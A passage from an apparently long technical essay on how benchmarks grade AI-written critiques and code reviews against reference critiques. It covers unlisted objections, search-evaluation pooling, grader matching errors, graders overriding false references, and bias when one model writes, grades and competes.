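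Wu also varied the number of AI reviewers. Four reviewers made 38 comments per paper, 9 of them unlisted, while ten made 94, 29 of them unlisted. The unlisted share was 24% with four reviewers but 36% among the 56 additional comments. Wu interprets this as a drawback of wider coverage, and the additional comments may have been worse. But the share would also rise if they were just as valid, because later comments are less likely to concern the flaws that everybody notices. Matching alone can't show whether a critic's additional objections are worse or are valid ones that the reference omits.

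### Unjudged documents in search evaluation

Researchers who test search engines have faced a similar problem for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents for each one. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, assessors judge only documents that the participating systems rank highly, typically 1,000 to 2,000 per query. The usual measures count every unjudged document as irrelevant, just as precision against a reference counts every unlisted objection as wrong.

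In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) tested how much missing relevance judgments matter. They took three TREC collections, deleted more and more of the judgments at random, and rescored the same search results each time. As they deleted judgments, average scores on the usual measures fell steadily, and the ranking of the systems moved away from the original.

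They proposed a measure called bpref, which ignores unjudged documents. It is based on how often a system ranks a document judged irrelevant above one judged relevant. Bpref's ranking of systems stayed essentially the same until they had deleted half of the judgments in the least stable collection, and three quarters in another.

Random deletion is the mild case because it affects all systems alike, whereas real gaps hurt some systems more than others. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues point out that pooling is inherently biased against systems that didn't contribute to the pool, since nobody has judged the documents that only they find. Buckley and Voorhees similarly worried that bpref itself might be unfair to a good system that works in a new way. A critic that looks for different flaws than the reference's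 author did is in the same position.

Benchmarks for critiques can't simply adopt bpref, because it needs documents that somebody has judged irrelevant. An ordinary reference critique lists only objections that its author considered right, and none that anyone has examined and rejected. A grader that ignored every unlisted objection would therefore have nothing to count against a critic.

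## Ways to give credit for unlisted objections

In the previous section's example, critic A makes 3 listed objections, 1 valid unlisted objection and 1 wrong one, while critic B makes 2, 5 and 1. B is the better critic, but matching alone gives it an F1 of only 0.33, compared with 0.67 for A. Benchmark designers can credit B's valid unlisted objections in several ways, but each has a drawback, and some still rank A first.

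### Judging precision on the merits

PeerReview Bench, from Kim and colleagues, uses the human reference only for recall. For precision, an AI agent judges each of the critic's objections without a reference, so an unlisted objection can count as right. The agent can open the manuscript, figures and code, and it can search the web except for the sites that host the published papers and their reviews. It answers the same three questions as the scientists did, and precision is the share of objections it finds correct, significant and well supported.

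The reference lists only human objections that passed all three questions. Kim and colleagues write that two scientists had to approve each objection, but most papers had only one scientist, so that person's approval must have been enough. Four papers dropped out because none of their human objections passed.

The table shows some of the results. Its third column gives the share of the same model's objections that passed when scientists rated them in the original study.

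| Critic | Precision, AI agent | Precision, scientists | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.81% | not rated | 26.55% | 41.38% |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 objections | 95.46% | not rated | 42.32% | 58.64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.92% | 60.0% | 32.28% | 47.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.49% | 53.1% | 38.39% | 50.89% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.35% | 50.2% | 37.65% | 44.14% |

GPT-5.4's precision did not fall when the higher limit let it raise more objections. It probably would have fallen if only matches had counted as right. Padding still lowers precision under this scheme. OpenAIReview, a public service built on Claude Opus 4.7, made 18.6 objections per paper, with a precision of 57.57% and a recall of 40.98%. The same model in Kim and colleagues' set-up made 4.7 objections per paper, with a precision of 71.47% and almost the same recall (39.00%).

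However, the agent is much more generous than the scientists. Its pass rate was higher than theirs by 29 points for GPT-5.2's objections and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.5's, but only 3 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The order of the three models stayed the same, while the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini grew from 10 points to 36. The four missing papers are far too few to explain these differences. One likely cause is the low standard in the agent's prompt, under which any criticism that would genuinely help the paper counts as significant.

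Kim and colleagues justify using an AI agent by its agreement with the scientists. The three models they tried agreed with the first scientist about correctness in 81.5% to 87.9% of cases, about as often as the second scientist did. But nearly nine in ten of the scientists' ratings were "correct", so an agent that rated everything correct would have agreed with them about as often as the best of the three models did.

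The objections that both scientists rejected are more informative. There were 36, and GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of them. In one of the 13, an AI reviewer claimed that a paper had attempted something mathematically impossible by estimating correlations between absolute abundances from relative ones. This is a real problem in statistics, but the paper's method had dealt with it. Ten of the 13 came from AI reviewers, whose confident technical language seems to have made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept their objections.

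GPT-5.4 also rejected 41 of the 743 objections that both scientists accepted, usually because the paper met part of the complaint. For example, one reviewer asked for sample sizes in a consistent place, and GPT-5.4 rejected this on the grounds that the paper usually gave them.

With a perfect judge, A's precision would be 4/5 and B's 7/8. Recall would still depend on the four listed flaws, so it would stay at 3/4 for A and 2/4 for B. F1 would then be 0.77 for A and 0.64 for B. The gap is much smaller than before, but the ranking is still wrong, because B's five valid unlisted objections add nothing to its recall. They do raise its precision, so deleting them would lower its F1 from 0.64 to 0.57, whereas under plain matching the same deletion raised it.

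### Reporting a known defect and usefulness separately

Some flaws come to light without a reviewer, because a program misbehaves, a user reports it and a programmer fixes it. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, built a benchmark for code review from such records. They started with SWE-Bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects and the fixes that followed, and worked backwards:

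1. Claude Opus 4.5 read each bug report and its fix, and decided whether a more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented the bug.
2. The researchers looked up which earlier change had last touched the repaired lines. From this they found the pull request, the set of changes that a programmer had proposed for review.
3. They kept the case only if the search led to exactly one pull request.
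4. Claude Opus 4.5 described the bug in fewer than 100 words, and this description became the reference.

The critic reviews the old pull request, and the benchmark records whether the critic finds the bug that surfaced later. One such bug was in a function that turned web addresses into links in Django, a web framework. The function measured the punctuation at the end of one version of the address and then cut it from another version with a different length, which left stray letters outside the link.

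The procedure reduced 2,294 bug reports to 584 cases. The published tests use 174 cases from a subset of SWE-Bench that people had checked.

A reference of this kind contains a defect that reviewers missed or let pass, whereas an ordinary reference lists what reviewers noticed. The pull requests in the tested set had received 36 comments on average, and the bugs still got into the program.

Two of the steps have weaknesses. In the first step, Claude Opus 4.5 sees the fix but not the pull request that the critic will review. Under its prompt, nearly any repair of a fault from an earlier change also counts as preventable, so some of the defects may be impossible to spot in the pull request. In the other step, the last change to a line is not always the one that broke it, since a programmer may only have moved or reformatted the line.

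A grader labels each of the critic's comments as a hit on the known defect, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Pereira and colleagues then report two measures:

- The *known-defect detection rate* is the share of cases in which at least one comment hits the known defect.
- The *usefulness rate* is the share of all comments that are either hits or valid suggestions.

They tested four models, both in a single pass and with repeated self-revision, in which the model looks for bugs that its first review missed. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product. The table gives some of the averages across three graders, which disagreed widely about usefulness.

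| System | Known defects detected | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, self-revision | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-revision | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-revision | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it caught only about 14 of the 174 defects. A combined score would have hidden the difference between these two results. A team that looked only at usefulness would prefer Gemini Code Assist to GPT-5-mini, which caught four times as many defects.

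The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini Code Assist, because the detection rate is measured with no limit on the number of comments. GPT-5.2 with self-revision wrote about nine comments per pull request and was told that reporting a potential bug is better than missing a real one. A product that comments sparingly would have a lower detection rate even if its individual comments were just as good.

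The usefulness rate is much less trustworthy than the detection rate. The grader can recognize a hit by comparing two descriptions, but it should check the code before calling any other comment valid. It gets only the bug description, the names of the repaired files, and the comment with its location. Its prompt also has instructions to choose noise "only … if really feel annoying or not helpful". The grader could therefore easily accept a plausible comment about a bug that doesn't exist.

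Here critic B correctly scores higher than critic A. Suppose they had reviewed a program, and the programmer had fixed the four listed flaws before release. Any later bug report would concern one of the other eight. If each of these is equally likely to be reported, A has a 1 in 8 chance (13%) of having caught the reported bug, and B has a 5 in 8 chance (63%). A perfect grader would mark 80% of A's comments and 88% of B's as useful.

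But the method needs a text that people keep using until its flaws appear, and a record that links each flaw to its origin. Even with software, three quarters of the bug reports dropped out. The bugs and fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

### Leaving the verdict open

An option that takes less work is to admit that the reference doesn't show whether an unlisted objection is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAURA*, which tests a system that gives a language model the surrounding code and similar past reviews before it comments on a change. Four experienced developers compared the system's reviews of 384 code changes with the human comments. They called a review "instrumental" if it fully matched the human comments, "helpful" if it partly did, "misleading" if it contradicted them or made no sense, and "uncertain" if it raised other points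 without any obvious error.

The label existed because the data came from 1,807 projects, and the developers couldn't know what each one required. A project's maintainers might have rejected even a sensible suggestion.

The raters reached no verdict on most of the reviews. The published percentages imply that 57.0% were uncertain when the system used GPT-4o, 68.0% for GPT-4o alone, and 80.7% for CodeReviewer, an older model trained for the task.

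An uncertain review also lowers a critic's main score, the share of reviews rated instrumental or helpful, as much as a misleading one does. GPT-4o with the new system scored 42.2%, but since only 0.8% of its reviews were misleading, the share of good ones could be from 42.2% to 99.2%. Some of the uncertain reviews were probably wrong in ways an outsider couldn't see.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), two senior software engineering students judged whether each model's comment described the same issue as the reference and, separately, whether it pointed to a genuine problem in the code.

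| Critic | Same issue as the reference | Genuine problem |
|---|---|---|
| MelcotCR, the researchers' own model | 29.72% | 81.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.11% | 83.61% |
| QWQ 32B | 20.28% | 78.33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.56% | 73.05% |

About half of MelcotCR's comments raised genuine problems that the reference didn't list. Counting all genuine problems instead of only reference matches also changes how the models compare. MelcotCR matched the reference almost twice as often as Qwen2.5 72B, but it led Qwen by only 9 points on genuine problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than MelcotCR on that measure.

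These figures may be too high. The students judged code from many projects while seeing only part of the program, and Zhang and colleagues' more experienced raters declined to decide in that situation. The two studies used different data, but some of the 81.67% would probably have been marked "uncertain" under the stricter rule.

An open verdict gives A and B each a range of possible precision scores. A has 3 matches among 5 objections, so its precision is between 0.60 and 1.00. B has 2 among 8, so its precision is between 0.25 and 1.00. These ranges reflect the uncertainty better than scores of 0.67 and 0.33, but they overlap too much to rank A and B, so they don't help a developer choose between the two.

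### Adding valid objections to the reference

The last option is to have someone judge each unlisted objection and add the valid ones to the reference, much as TREC's assessors do with search results. A and B raised five valid unlisted flaws between them, so the reference would grow from four flaws to nine. A would match 4 of the 9 and B would match 7. B would then lead by a wide margin, with an F1 score of 14/17, or 0.82, against 8/14, or 0.57, for A.

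Both scores are still too high because the pool lacks three flaws that neither critic found. The pool also favours the critics whose objections it contains. To show how much, we can add a critic C that is as good as B, with 7 valid objections and 1 wrong one. C's valid objections are 2 listed flaws, 2 that only B had raised, and the 3 that neither critic found. The table gives each critic's F1 as the reference grows.

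| Reference | Flaws listed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With A's valid objections | 5 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| With A's and B's | 9 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| With A's, B's and C's | 12 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each critic scores highest just after its own objections are added to the list. If the benchmark stopped collecting objections after B, C would score 0.47 against B's 0.82, although the two are equally good. If only A had contributed, the benchmark would still rank A and B incorrectly. A benchmark can check for this bias by removing one critic's contributions at a time and rescoring. Without B's contributions, B's score falls from 0.82 to 0.46, so a newcomer as good as B would be badly underrated.

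The only full solution is to judge every new critic's new objections and then rescore all the earlier critics. This takes considerable work but may be feasible. On PeerReview Bench's 78 papers, a critic with 4.2 objections per paper makes about 330 in total. If 26% of them have no human counterpart, as in the *Nature* data, scientists would have to judge about 85. At seven minutes each, getting one opinion on each objection would take ten hours, and getting two would take twenty. The scientists would also have to come from the right fields. A critic that makes 19 objections per paper would require far more of their time.

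AI reviewers tend to raise the same objections as each other, so a pool of objections filled mainly by AI critics would favour later AI critics over people, even if every objection were valid. Kim and colleagues avoid this by keeping only human objections in their reference, but their recall gives no credit for anything the human reviewers missed.

Lan and colleagues planned to replace references with better critiques from newer models. This is riskier than adding to the references, because a critique can be better overall and still omit something the old one contained. In the example, if B's critique became the reference after its wrong objection was removed, two real flaws from the old list would be lost. B would then score 0.93 and A at most 0.50.

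CriticEval's references always count as an 8, so replacing one with a better critique would lower the score of an unchanged critique, and scores from before and after the replacement wouldn't be comparable. Someone also has to judge whether the new critique is better. If the grader does this, the new references will reflect its preferences, and critics that share them will score higher.

### Judging one claim at a time

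To give credit for an unlisted objection, someone has to judge it without a reference, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary. Using a known defect avoids this judgment only for objections about that defect, and labeling an objection "uncertain" only postpones the judgment.

Judging a single objection is still easier than judging a whole critique unaided, because the grader knows where to look and what is supposed to be wrong.

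*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference to compare models on maths that people may not fully understand. Eight models wrote 352 questions and tried to answer each other's, producing 2,464 answers. The model that wrote a question could then attack an answer, but only with a specific claim and support for it, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow.

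The attacker and the defender could debate the claim for up to five turns each. Models not involved in the debate then voted on the claim. A unanimous vote was final. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided whether to uphold the claim, reject it or leave it unresolved. People spent only about 90 hours on this, despite the large number of answers, because they reviewed just the claims on which the models disagreed.

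Marro and colleagues also tried each model in place of the human adjudicators. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, ranked the eight models almost the same way people did. But models of such different strength are easy to rank, so this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 judged most of the individual disputes correctly. A unanimous vote among models can also be wrong, since they often make the same mistakes.

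A benchmark for critiques could add upheld unlisted objections to the reference and put rejected ones on a second list, which would make a measure like bpref possible. Precision could then be the share of objections with a verdict that were upheld, and objections that nobody had judged would count neither for nor against a critic. If unresolved objections carried no penalty, a critic could fill its critique with vague complaints that nobody can refute, so the critic should have to support its objections.

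Marro and colleagues restrict their method to fields where a short excerpt is enough to prove an error. But many objections in critiques say that something is missing. To confirm that a paper never corrects for a known bias, for example, the judge has to read all of it, including the supplementary files. In the *Nature* study, scientists named one of the AI reviewers' most common faults as saying something was missing when the paper contained it, and 37 comments were about such objections. An AI judge that loses track of long documents in the same way would uphold them.

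An objection can be correct without being worth making. The scientists agreed much less often on significance than on correctness, so adjudicators can probably keep false objections out of a pooled reference more reliably than trivial ones. A critic that raises many true but trivial points would benefit from each one the adjudicators let in.

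## How the grader misreads or overrides the reference

A grader can make three kinds of mistake when using a reference critique. It can match two objections that make different points, fail to match two that make the same point in different words, or override the reference and rely on its own assessment of the response. Researchers can measure false matches and missed matches with human-labelled pairs of objections. Overrides are harder to assess, because a grader that overrules a bad reference may give a fairer score than one that follows it.

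### False matches and missed matches

The test that Kim and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4, with 164 hand-labelled pairs of objections, gives two measures of how well a grader matches:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real matches that the grader finds. GPT-5.4 found 61 of 70, or 87.1%.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-matching pairs that the grader rejects. GPT-5.4 rejected 91 of 94, or 96.8%.

These figures look better than they are, because 43% of the test pairs were real matches. In the study itself, GPT-5.4 compared every objection by one reviewer with every objection by another, and very few of those pairs make the same criticism. With so many chances to go wrong, even a small rate of false matches adds up. GPT-5.4 reported a match in 6.0% of the pairs from two human reviewers, and this observed rate mixes real matches with false ones:

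observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 6%, the estimated true match rate is 0.028 / 0.839, or about 3.3%. The published figure is 3.4%, presumably because the unrounded observed rate was slightly above 6%. Among 10,000 such pairs, there would be about 335 real matches. The grader would find about 290 of them and add about 310 false ones, so roughly half of its matches would be wrong. On the hand-labelled pairs, only 3 of its 64 matches were wrong.

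The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to the other kinds of pairs.

| Objections by | Observed match rate | Corrected match rate | Matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | about 51% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | about 40% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | about 12% |

For two AI reviewers, the false matches and the missed ones nearly cancel, so correcting for them hardly changes the match rate, even though about one match in eight is wrong. The correction can fix a rate over many pairs but not a critic's score on a single paper, because it doesn't identify which matches are false.

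Overall accuracy hides the problem. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 92.7% of the test pairs, but if only 3.4% of human pairs really match, a grader that never reported a match would be right on 96.6% of human pairs, about as often as GPT-5.4.

The correction is shaky because the specificity depends on just three mistakes. The corrected rate for human pairs would be 5.7% with one mistake, 0.8% with five, and negative with six.

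The test pairs may also be unusual. In 29% of the non-matching ones, both objections concern the same part of the paper, compared with about 9% of the non-matching human pairs in the study. Such pairs are probably the easiest to match by mistake, so GPT-5.4 may do better on ordinary pairs than on the test, and the correction may remove too many matches. The researchers found the 70 matching pairs by looking for counterparts themselves, so the test probably leaves out matches that are hard to notice, and the true sensitivity may be lower than 87.1%.

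False matches also reward long critiques. If a listed objection counts as found when anything in the critique matches it, every additional objection is another chance for a false match. Suppose a critic has missed a listed objection, and the grader wrongly matches 3.2% of non-matching pairs, with each error independent of the others. A critic with 5 objections then has a 15% chance of getting credit anyway, and one with 15 has a 39% chance. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are rough.

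The choice among strong models made little difference to matching. Kim and colleagues tried six language models on the same 164 pairs, and four of them tied at 92.7%. The weakest, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 89.0%, which is six more mistakes than GPT-5.4. The difference would be serious if all six were false matches, because GPT-5.4 made only three false matches. Two embedding models, which compare numerical representations of the texts, reached 77.4% and 80.5%, even though the researchers had tuned the models' thresholds on the same pairs.

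### Graders that overrule the reference

A grader can also understand both texts and still not follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested this on question answering, where a reference is short and it is clear what following it means. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with false ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor.

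Each question came with two answers to grade, one agreeing with the true reference and the other with the false one. The grader was supposed to accept whichever answer agreed with the reference it was given. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 served as graders.

The table shows how often four of the graders graded correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions. The false references here were random answers to other questions, matched only by type, such as a person or a number. The last two columns break down the results with false references.

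| Grader | True reference | False reference | Accepted the answer that agreed with the false reference | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

With false references, GPT-4o did no better than a grader that marks every answer wrong. It usually rejected answers that agreed with the reference because it judged both to be false. The small Qwen model accepted answers that agreed with a false reference, but in 76% of cases it also accepted the true answer, which contradicted the reference. A critique grader that behaved like GPT-4o would deny credit for objections in the reference that it judged to be wrong, while one that behaved like Qwen would give credit for points the reference lacks.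 GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

Lee and colleagues found good evidence that the graders' own beliefs were responsible. When they replaced the original reference with a grader's own, different answer, accuracy hardly changed. Graders did worse when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and they accepted false references more often for facts that change quickly.

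Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped partly, reducing its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2. In the Bing Russell case, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that "the reference entity is incorrect" and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

Random false answers are an extreme test. With more plausible false answers, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8.4 and 13.0 on the other datasets, while GPT-5 lost at most 1.3. So graders at least as good as GPT-5 may rarely override a short, clear reference, even a false one.

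Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question answering, and grading critiques differs from grading answers in ways that could make overrides rarer or more common. A grader that matches objections has to decide whether two texts make the same point, not whether either is correct, so its own assessment of the work has less room to affect the score. But a reference critique contains several debatable judgements, and a grader that gives one overall score can ignore an objection it considers petty without the omission showing. A grader can also add its own objections, as GPT-4-turbo did in CriticEval's translation case, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. A direct test could replace some of the reference's true objections with false ones and measure how often graders give critiques credit for repeating the false ones.

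How often a grader overrides the reference probably also depends on how much it can see. MetaJudge's grader never sees the response, whereas Kim and colleagues' matching grader gets the paper and its supplementary material. The extra context helps the grader recognize that two differently worded objections concern the same calculation, but also gives it more grounds to second-guess both.

### When following the reference is a mistake

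A grader that always ignores the reference is doing reference-free grading, even if the reference is in its prompt. But a grader that follows the reference blindly rejects valid objections that the reference doesn't list, and marks critics down for leaving out false objections that it does list.

The swapped-reference experiment can't show whether obeying or overriding the reference is worse in practice, because all its replacement references were false by design and it counted every override as an error. Suppose the escargot reference had a false fifth objection, that escargot is a fish dish. A critic that raised only the four true objections would get a recall of 4 out of 5 from a grader that followed the reference. A grader that correctly judged the fifth objection false could ignore it and give full marks. But it might also ignore a true objection that it wrongly judged false, so overriding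 the reference helps only when the grader is more accurate than the person who wrote the reference.

A grader should accept the reference as written when deciding whether an objection matches a listed one, but it has to judge the response itself when deciding whether an unlisted objection is valid. PeerReview Bench separates these tasks by using the reference only for recall. CriticEval combines them in a single score, so a low score could mean that the critique differs from the reference or that the grader disagrees with the critique. Neither design corrects a false objection in the reference, so someone has to remove it before grading begins.

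### How much the choice of grader matters

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares two graders for MetaJudge: Qwen-Plus, a relatively weak model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The two graders gave the tested models nearly the same average scores, with an R-squared of 0.983 (where 1 means that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly) and a typical difference of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, a weak grader can match reasons well because the task is fairly light.

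Two graders' averages can agree even when their individual decisions don't. Fichtl and colleagues' two matching methods, for example, agreed on average coverage but not on the matches behind it. If two graders typically differed by 0.2 on a single case, in random directions, their averages over 1,000 cases would differ by only about 0.006. The comparison of Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-R1 also can't reveal mistakes that both graders make. It supports using either grader to compare models' averages, but not relying on either one's score for a single critique.

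In CR-Bench-v2, the choice of grader mattered much more. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash classify the same code review comments with the same prompt. The table shows their results for four of the nine systems, in percent.

| System | Known defects detected: GPT-5.4 | Claude | DeepSeek | Useful comments: GPT-5.4 | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
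| GPT-5.2, self-revision | 34.5 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 99.4 | 89.5 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, self-revision | 37.4 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 97.5 | 78.5 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-revision | 23.6 | 19.5 | 21.8 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 38.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 6.3 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 81.7 | 52.2 | 25.9 |

GPT-5.4 marked 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments as noise, while DeepSeek marked 58.3% of the same comments as noise. The graders agreed much more closely on detected defects, where the largest gap in the table is about 9 points.

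This is probably because a grader can recognize a known defect from the bug description but has to judge every other comment by its own standards, and GPT-5.4's standards are evidently very different from DeepSeek's.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the graders agree on the direction of differences but not on their size, and they advise comparing systems only under the same grader. For example, all three graders found that self-revision helped every model they tested. But the direction can also depend on the grader when two systems are close. GPT-5-mini with self-revision detected more defects than GPT-5.2 according to GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but fewer according to Claude. So a single grader's ranking of the best systems would have been unreliable here.

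### Checks against people

Agreement between graders doesn't show that any of them is right, so Pereira and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three expert developers. The experts sorted 60 of GPT-5.2's comments into hits on the known defect, valid suggestions and noise. Claude chose the same label as the majority of experts for 43 of the 60 (71.7%). With so few comments, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 59% to 82%.

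Claude's most common mistake was to label a hit as only a valid suggestion. These missed matches would help explain why Claude gave the lowest detection rate of the three graders for eight of the nine systems. They would also mean that some systems catch more known defects than Claude counted.

The experts agreed with each other on only 48% to 75% of the comments, depending on the pair. Claude's agreement with the majority is near the top of that range, but a majority is easier to agree with than one person because it reduces the effect of individual quirks.

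Pereira and colleagues call Claude a statistically justified substitute for an individual expert. They base this on a test that leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether Claude agrees with the other two about as well as that expert does. The test gives Claude a head start because it is cheaper than a person. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude could replace none of the three experts with a head start of 0.1, two with 0.3, and all three with 0.5. The result therefore supports using Claude to save time and money, but it doesn't show that Claude judges comments as well as an expert.

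In a larger check, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several scoring methods. Their paper, *From Static to Dynamic*, introduced MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 code reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions. Before choosing a scoring method, they had four senior developers read a 10% sample of the models' comments and decide which known defects the models had found. They then measured how well each method agreed with the developers, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

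| Scoring method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (text similarity) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (text similarity) | 0.27 |
| Language model gives a quality score | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Language model checks for each known defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 count words or word sequences that two texts share, so they underrate a critique that describes a listed flaw in different words from the reference. They can also give a high score to a comment that repeats the reference's vocabulary but objects to the wrong line of code.

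The ranges for the language models come from three graders: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even the worst of them did better at checking for defects than the best did at giving a quality score, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of grader. The comparison is somewhat unfair to quality scores because the developers also recorded only whether comments found known defects. A clear and useful comment about another problem would deserve a high quality score but get no credit in the developers' labels. The results show that checking for each defect is the best of these methods for measuring recall, which is how Zheng and colleagues use it, but not that it is the best measure of a review's overall quality.

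Checks like this are still uncommon in code review research. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most benchmarks that use a language model as grader don't report how well its scores correlate with human ratings. Several of the studies used both a model grader and some kind of human validation, but without a published comparison, readers can't tell how much of a score reflects the grader's preferences. Khan and colleagues recommend requiring every such benchmark to report the correlation on a separate set of examples rated by experts.

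A correlation would help, but it can be high even when the errors are very large. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek ranked the eight language-model set-ups in CR-Bench-v2 by usefulness with a rank correlation of about 0.98, yet their scores for the same set-up differed by 19 to 59 points. For graders that match objections, sensitivity and specificity are more informative. They need to come from pairs like those the benchmark produces, with enough non-matching pairs that three mistakes wouldn't change the estimate much.

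## Critique ability or agreement with the reference's author

Even with a perfect grader and a reference free of false objections, a critic may score high because it is good at finding flaws in general, or only because it tends to notice the same things as the reference's author.

The score usually reflects partly ability and partly agreement with the reference's author, since a competent author lists real flaws and a critic can't match them without finding them. A good critic that looks for different things than the author does should still score fairly well if the score measures ability, but will score badly if it measures agreement.

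How much this distinction matters depends on the task. If a message consoling a friend who has lost a job is bad, that is mainly because people find it dismissive, so a critic that can predict people's objections is finding the flaws. But a formula in a physics paper can be wrong even if reviewers tend not to notice, and a critic that only predicts their objections would then tend to miss the error too.

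### One model as author, grader and critic

In CriticEval, GPT-4-turbo drafted the references and graded the critiques. It also ranked first as a critic, scoring 7.84, just below the 8 that the scale assigns to the references. This result could reflect critique ability, since GPT-4-turbo was one of the strongest models of its time, or agreement with the references it had drafted.

Other results from Lan and colleagues suggest that ability accounts for part of it. GPT-4-turbo did best at correcting maths and code, which were scored using answer keys and tests. It was also far better at rating other models' critiques. Its ratings had a correlation of 62.90 with those given by three people, compared with 38.89 for Claude-instant, the next best model in the main comparison. Resemblance to the references can hardly explain a gap this large.

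There is also weak evidence that resembling the reference didn't earn an enormous bonus. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference corrections too, yet on the five tasks where the grader compared corrections with these, it scored 7.69, slightly less than Claude-instant's 7.72. But every model worked from the same reference critiques, which probably made their corrections alike, and people had revised the reference corrections more than the reference critiques. Resemblance could therefore still have earned critiques a moderate bonus, which might be enough to change the winner, since GPT-4-turbo led second-place GLM4 by only 0.35 points.

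*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the same overlap of roles. It studied whether reward models choose the better of two responses for the right reasons. For each response pair from HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged the human evaluators' comments into one reference. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which response is better, so the researchers told Gemini-3-Pro which response was better and had it write the reasons. Gemini-3-Pro then graded every critic's reasons, including its own, against these references.

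The table shows how often four of the critics picked the right response and, when they did, how often their reasons missed the reference's decisive points.

| Critic | HelpSteer3: right picks | Reasons missed | RewardBench 2: right picks | Reasons missed | PPE-Preference: right picks | Reasons missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 92.0% | 1.7% | 62.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 90.1% | 4.8% | 69.8% | 8.3% |
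| GPT-5, thinking version | 76.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 3.4% | 64.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking version | 79.9% | 12.5% | 93.1% | 5.1% | 68.7% | 8.7% |

Gemini-3-Pro's reasons matched the references best on all three collections, but it was never the best at picking the right response. On PPE-Preference it picked the right response less often than the other three models, yet its reasons almost always matched the references. A more likely explanation than better judgement is that Gemini-3-Pro gives much the same reasons when it picks the right response unaided as when it is told the answer, so the test largely compares the model with itself.

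Lai and colleagues compared the grader's decisions with human ones on 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B and found agreement with an F1 of 0.90. This supports its grading of Qwen's critiques, but it doesn't test whether Gemini-3-Pro grades its own critiques too leniently.

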